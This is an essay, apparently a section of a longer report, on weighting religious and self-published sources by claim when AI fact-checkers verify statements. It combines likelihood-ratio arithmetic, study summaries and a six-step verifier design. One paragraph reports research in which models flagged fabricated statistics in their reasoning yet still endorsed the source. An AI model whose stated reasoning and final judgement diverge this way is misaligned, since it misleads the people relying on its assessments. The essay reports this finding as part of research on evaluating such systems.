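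The idea of making a source's credibility depend on the claim is older than today's language models. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for deciding which of several conflicting sources is right, describes systems that gave one website separate reliabilities for different topics or attributes. By contrast, *AuthorityBench* (2026) defines authority as a "content-agnostic property of a publisher", meaning it stays the same whatever the publisher writes about. This definition is reasonable for measuring how well known a publisher is, but not for measuring how good its evidence is for a particular claim.

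### How much a statement should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes its use by forensic experts, who compare how probable a match between two samples is if they have the same source and if they don't. For a statement on a website, the calculation is:

ratio = P(statement appears, if the claim is true) / P(statement appears, if the claim is false)

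odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds are 1, or a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a verifier starts with even odds on whether a church teaches a doctrine, p. If the church teaches p, the probability that its official site includes the statement "we teach p" is 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.02, which allows for outdated pages, mistakes and forgeries. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so finding the statement raises the probability that the church teaches p to 45/46, or about 0.98.

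If the claim is p itself, the church will assert it on its site with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is true, because the church believes p. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the probability of p stays at 0.5. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) uses the standard term "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of this ratio. In base 10, the site has a weight of 1.65 for the claim about the church's teaching and 0 for the doctrine.

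Someone who believes that God guides the church could object to the second calculation. On that view, the church is more likely to teach p if p is true than if p is false, so the ratio is greater than 1. The verifier has no neutral way to estimate the ratio, so it should leave the bare claim unsettled instead of reporting 0.5 as a finding.

These probabilities are illustrative, but the attributed claim would still be likely if some of them were quite different. If the chance of a false "we teach p" were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the ratio would be 9 and the final probability 0.90. The starting odds can matter more. If the claim had a 1% chance of being true beforehand, a ratio of 45 would raise the probability to only 0.31. A verifier should therefore look for a second source when a doctrine seems very surprising.

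Groups can also try to manipulate the calculation by misdescribing themselves. They have little reason to do this with ordinary doctrines, which they want people to follow, but a group accused of a secret teaching may deny it even if the accusation is true. Suppose the group would deny it with a probability of 0.9 if the accusation is false and 0.8 if it is true. The ratio is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, so the denial lowers the probability of the secret teaching only from 0.50 to 0.47. Wikipedia similarly excludes unduly self-serving statements from its allowance for self-description.

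A group could also add invented figures to its site, such as a survey in which 98% of members endorse a teaching. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that, across more than a million trials, six models usually accepted fabricated statistics when they combined several sources, though they reliably detected the same fabrications in isolation. Some models noted the problem in their reasoning but still endorsed the source. A verifier should therefore check such figures separately before the judging model reads them alongside other evidence.

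### What a missing statement shows

The same method applies when the verifier reads an official site and doesn't find the doctrine. If the church openly teaches p, the probability that the site omits it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. If the church doesn't teach p, the probability of omission is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The ratio is about 0.10, so the omission is strong evidence against the claim that the church openly teaches p.

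If the church conceals a teaching and would state it on the site with a probability of only 0.05, the ratio is instead 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so the omission is almost no evidence either way.

| What the verifier finds on the official site | Claim | Ratio | Probability, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We teach p" | The church teaches p | 45 | 0.98 |
| An assertion of p | p is true | 1 | 0.50 |
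| No mention of p | The church openly teaches p | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| No mention of p | The church teaches p in secret | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference in people. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) tested the prediction that people learn more from an absence the less they expected it. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* also considers the source's motives. On its account, silence is most revealing when a source wants to say something but has to be accurate. If a church accused of once teaching p replies only that it doesn't teach p now, its failure to deny the past teaching is some evidence that the accusation is true.

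A verifier can also treat the church as silent when its search has missed the relevant page. Suppose the search tool finds a relevant page 60% of the time. The probability of finding no statement is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 for an openly taught doctrine and 1 − 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.99 for one that the church doesn't teach. The ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.47, and the final probability from 0.09 to 0.32. Unless the verifier has searched the whole site, it should label the claim "unsupported", not "contradicted".

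Small traditions need the same caution because they publish little. If a community's five-page website would mention a given doctrine with a probability of 0.2, an omission has a ratio of 0.8/0.98, or 0.82, and lowers the probability only to 0.45. Asking a language model to describe the publisher may not help much. *MEDIAREF* (2026), which tests automatically written background checks on news outlets, found that models tended to write vague or useless descriptions when they lacked information about an outlet. It suggests that small outlets attract little outside scrutiny even when they are trustworthy on local matters. Claim-dependent credibility can stop a verifier from penalising a small community for its obscurity, but it doesn't make up for the lack of written sources.

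### Research on claim-dependent credibility

Researchers have yet to measure credibility claim by claim on a large scale. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, but say that large datasets of such differences don't exist. They therefore used only news sites, which cover many subjects, and gave each site one reliability score.

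They asked 13 models a question with a numerical answer, then told them that a named site gave a different figure. In comparisons between pairs of sites, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at recognising accurate claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

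Asking the models to rate each site before answering helped, although the correlation with reliability was still only 0.089. The models' ratings agreed moderately with the experts' scores, at 0.41, and the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore misjudged some sources and did not fully apply their own judgements. A developer should make the choice of source an explicit step in the verifier, because a judging model may not make that choice unprompted.

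The missing data is less of an obstacle for religious claims if developers score sources by role instead of rating each website. Rating all 9,850 sources in Media Bias/Fact Check's database on seven kinds of claim would take 68,950 judgements. Rating six roles, such as official body, individual jurist and outside scholar, would take 42. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also scored sources by type, but each type's score stayed the same whatever the claim.

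Language models already vary their trust by subject, though not always for good reasons. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models obscure, deliberately meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in 10 of 12 comparisons and about equal in the other two. When Guan rewrote them in the vocabulary of physics, the leader's rating fell in all 12, and the scientist was rated higher in 10. In an earlier study of 24 countries, people had found the scientist more credible even on the New Age statements. Since the statements were meaningless, the models seem to have based their ratings on how well the vocabulary matched the speaker.

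In another experiment, Guan gave the models the records of two fictional villagers, one of whom had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The villagers then endorsed explanations of local events, such as a recurring fever. For explanations involving natural causes, five of the six models gave the better forecaster's explanation 18 to 30 points more credence on a 100-point scale. For explanations involving spirits, the advantage was at most 6 points.

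The models' low initial credence in the spiritual claims could have produced this gap, so Guan repeated the test with the models answering as residents of a village that accepts spirits. The gap remained in four of the five models. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits, so the models' caution is sensible. But the experiment used only eight pairs of explanations, all bare claims, and it doesn't show whether a model would trust the same villager to report what the village teaches.

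Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, come closer to a working system. They score each pair of query and page instead of labelling the publisher. A reviewer rates four things from 0 to 1: the source's stake in the question (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how far it hides its stake (O), and how independent it appears (P). The score is their geometric mean:

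score = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

The system can then pass the page, add a note about the source's stake, exclude the page or send it to a person for review. If a site looks like a neutral encyclopedia of Islam but one movement secretly funds it, the ratings might be 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.87, which is above the main threshold of 0.50. A jurist's office that is completely open about its identity has an O of 0, so its score is 0 and its page passes.

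This works well for questions about the jurist's own rulings, but an openly sectarian site would also score 0 on a question about a rival sect, where its stake matters a great deal. For religious claims, the system should add a note whenever the stake is high, even if the source is open about it.

Zhou and colleagues have tested the method only in a small pilot. Two reviewers divided 200 real pages between them, so no page has two independent ratings. Of the 186 pages they could score, 72 reached the threshold. Withholding those pages would be a large loss for a claim with few sources, since it would leave only 61.7% of the evidence, weighted by search rank. The pilot did not test whether the method improves answers.

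The best evidence on where to use credibility in a verifier comes from Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They collected 611 claims for which a web search returned conflicting pages and tested three open models, using Media Bias/Fact Check for information about publishers.

| Use of credibility, with the model answering directly | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
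|---|---|
| Remove pages from publishers with low credibility | 0 to +0.2 |
| Add a credibility score to each passage's ranking | −3.6 to −2.5 |
| Give the model a written description of each publisher | +0.8 to +2.3 |

The gains are small, and the models are old. But the order was the same for all three models, and the researchers' explanation applies to religious sources too. Converting a written description into one score loses information, and the most credible publisher may not have the most relevant page. A verifier should therefore give the judging model a description of the page's source, such as "the office of the jurist whose ruling the claim describes", instead of a score.

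### Company websites as a precedent

There is a precedent in financial research for trusting an interested party's account of itself. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) grades reports that four AI research agents wrote about listed companies. One measure is the share of citations that go to high-trust websites, which include the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Reuters, CNBC and companies' investor-relations sites, where they publish information for shareholders. The low-trust group includes X and Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish their own analysis. In one set of reports, 88% of the citations by OpenAI's agent went to high-trust sites, compared with 55% for Grok's.

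A filter against partisan or self-published sources would exclude a company's investor-relations pages, because the company has a stake in what investors think of it and no outside editor approves the pages. Yet an analyst who wants the company's reported revenue would normally look there first.

The analogy with religion is imperfect because the law punishes companies for lying to investors. A listed company that invents a profit risks fines and lawsuits, and its executives may go to prison. These penalties raise the likelihood ratio by reducing the chance that a false figure appears. A church that misstates its doctrine usually faces no comparable penalty.

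The threat of prosecution matters less for doctrine than for a company's profit, which exists independently of the announcement, because an authorised body often makes something official doctrine by declaring it. A closer financial parallel is a dividend announcement, which is excellent evidence even without that threat because the board decides the dividend. Clergy and members also use official statements of doctrine, and many would notice an error.

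The analogy is much weaker for what religious bodies publish about their membership, finances and history. These facts don't depend on what the body declares, and it may want to exaggerate or hide them. In the United States, churches don't have to file the annual financial return that most other charities do. A verifier should therefore give a church's site high credibility for "the church teaches infant baptism" and much lower credibility for "the church has 10 million active members".

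An omission from a company's filings can also be more informative than one from a religious body's publications, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose many important facts. No similar law requires a religious body to publish all its teachings.

Haque and colleagues' measure supports trusting what sources say about themselves, but it doesn't vary with the claim. It rates each domain as either high-trust or low-trust, so a company's site is trusted as much on "our product is the best on the market" as on last quarter's revenue. It also identifies investor-relations sites by the prefix "investor." or "ir.", which any domain owner can add to an address. A rule that identified official religious sites by similar clues would be easy to exploit. Developers should instead keep a register of exact addresses and have a person confirm each one.

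### A revised verification procedure

A verifier with claim-dependent credibility could work in six steps:

1. Keep the attribution when splitting the text into claims.
2. Classify each claim by kind, such as an official teaching, a majority opinion or a claim about the world.
3. Select the authorities for that kind of claim.
4. Record the school, rank and date of every document.
5. Look for a source outside the tradition.
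6. Return a verdict that names whose position the evidence establishes.

The second step is the riskiest. If the verifier misclassifies the bare claim "p is true" as "the church teaches p", it will apply a ratio of 45 instead of the correct ratio of 1 and assign a religious doctrine a 0.98 probability of being true. When the classification is uncertain, the verifier should check whether the church teaches p, state in the verdict that it used this reading, and leave open whether p is true.

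The third step has to match more than the topic. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that Wikipedia works better for popular claims and PubMed, a database of medical research, for technical ones. *W-RAG* (2026) automates a similar choice by weighting each collection of documents mainly by how far its topics overlap with the input. This would help a verifier choose a library of Islamic law over a medical database, but not choose between collections of Sunni and Twelver rulings on combining prayers, since both cover the topic equally well. The verifier also has to match the school named in the claim.

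The fourth step has a useful model in finance. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a verifier that, before using evidence, checks whether it concerns the same company, reporting period, accounting basis and version as the claim. A mismatch does not by itself count as a contradiction, so a quarterly profit figure can't refute a claim about the full year.

For religious law, the equivalent is to check the school, the jurist, the date, and whether the answer is a definite ruling or a precaution. A Hanafi ruling would fail the school check for a claim about Twelver law, so the verifier could not use it to label the claim contradicted. This check alone would prevent the error that the Sunni source list produces.

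The fifth step, consulting an outside source, adds most when that source is independent of the church's site. Suppose a historian's account of the church's teaching has a likelihood ratio of 5. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the ratios of independent observations multiply, so the site and the historian together give 45 × 5 = 225 and a probability of 0.996. If the historian copied the site, the second ratio is 1 and the total remains 45. The verifier should multiply the ratios, not the final odds, because the final odds from each source already include the starting odds.

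The same problem arises in medical verification when several papers report one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how language models give such papers too much credit. One of its prompts states that reports from the same study may add detail but do not count as independent corroboration. *AutoVerifier* (2026) rates independence as high, medium or low based on shared authors, shared institutions and citation links. Either approach would treat a church's website, newspaper and seminary as closely related sources on its doctrine.

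The sixth step requires more labels than most verifiers have. The table shows how they could apply to different claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Twelver law lets the noon and afternoon prayers be combined without travel or need | Supported as the position of Twelver jurists |
| Twelver law permits chess without bets | Internal disagreement: Khomeini permitted it under a condition; al-Sistani forbids it |
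| A Muslim may combine the two prayers without travel or need | Evidence can't settle this: Twelver law permits it; most Sunni jurists forbid it |
| A small church with a five-page website teaches infant baptism | Unsupported: no statement found, and the church publishes little |
| A healing church teaches that prayer cures diabetes | Supported as the church's teaching; medical evidence contradicts the cure |

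The verifier could count the chess claim as partially supported and exclude the bare ruling from the score. The investment verifier already uses a "not applicable" label for content it can't check as fact, and doesn't count that content as an error.

A verifier that stops at the first supporting page will miss internal disagreements. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) compared advice for transplant patients in handbooks from different institutions, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates. For a claim about a whole school of law, the verifier should therefore consult several of its leading jurists before reporting agreement.

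The diabetes example raises the serious objection that harmful medical advice could pass as doctrine. A reader may see "supported" and stop reading, or another program may copy the label without the explanation. Language models can also be misled. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the accuracy they lost to misleading endorsements grew from 0.019 to 0.356 as the endorser's apparent expertise increased. The endorsers were students and professionals in fields such as medicine and law, not clergy, but a religious title might have a similar effect.

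Claim-dependent credibility reduces this danger if the verifier applies it fully. The church's site has a high ratio for what the church teaches but a ratio of about 1 for whether prayer cures diabetes, so the second claim needs medical evidence. A system that gave the church one high score would be much more likely to accept the claim about diabetes. Attribution alone is not enough, because a writer could reword ten false claims about cures as ten true statements about what healers teach and receive a perfect factuality score. When an attributed claim contains a testable health claim, the verifier should check both the attribution and the health claim and show the two results together, with the medical result first if the advice could hurt someone.

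Someone also has to choose the authorities, whatever calculation the verifier uses. The choice is easier when the claim names a specific body or person. Hardly anyone would dispute that al-Sistani's office can state al-Sistani's rulings, but no person or body is as widely accepted as speaking for Islam. If a claim says only "Islam teaches" or "Hindus believe", the verifier should report the positions of named groups and not treat one as speaking for the whole tradition. A developer can publish the register of authorities with a reason for each entry, so that members of a tradition and outside scholars can challenge it. Some disputes will remain, especially where two bodies each claim to be the only legitimate leadership of the same church. The register should then list both under the names they use, and the verdict should identify which one issued the teaching.
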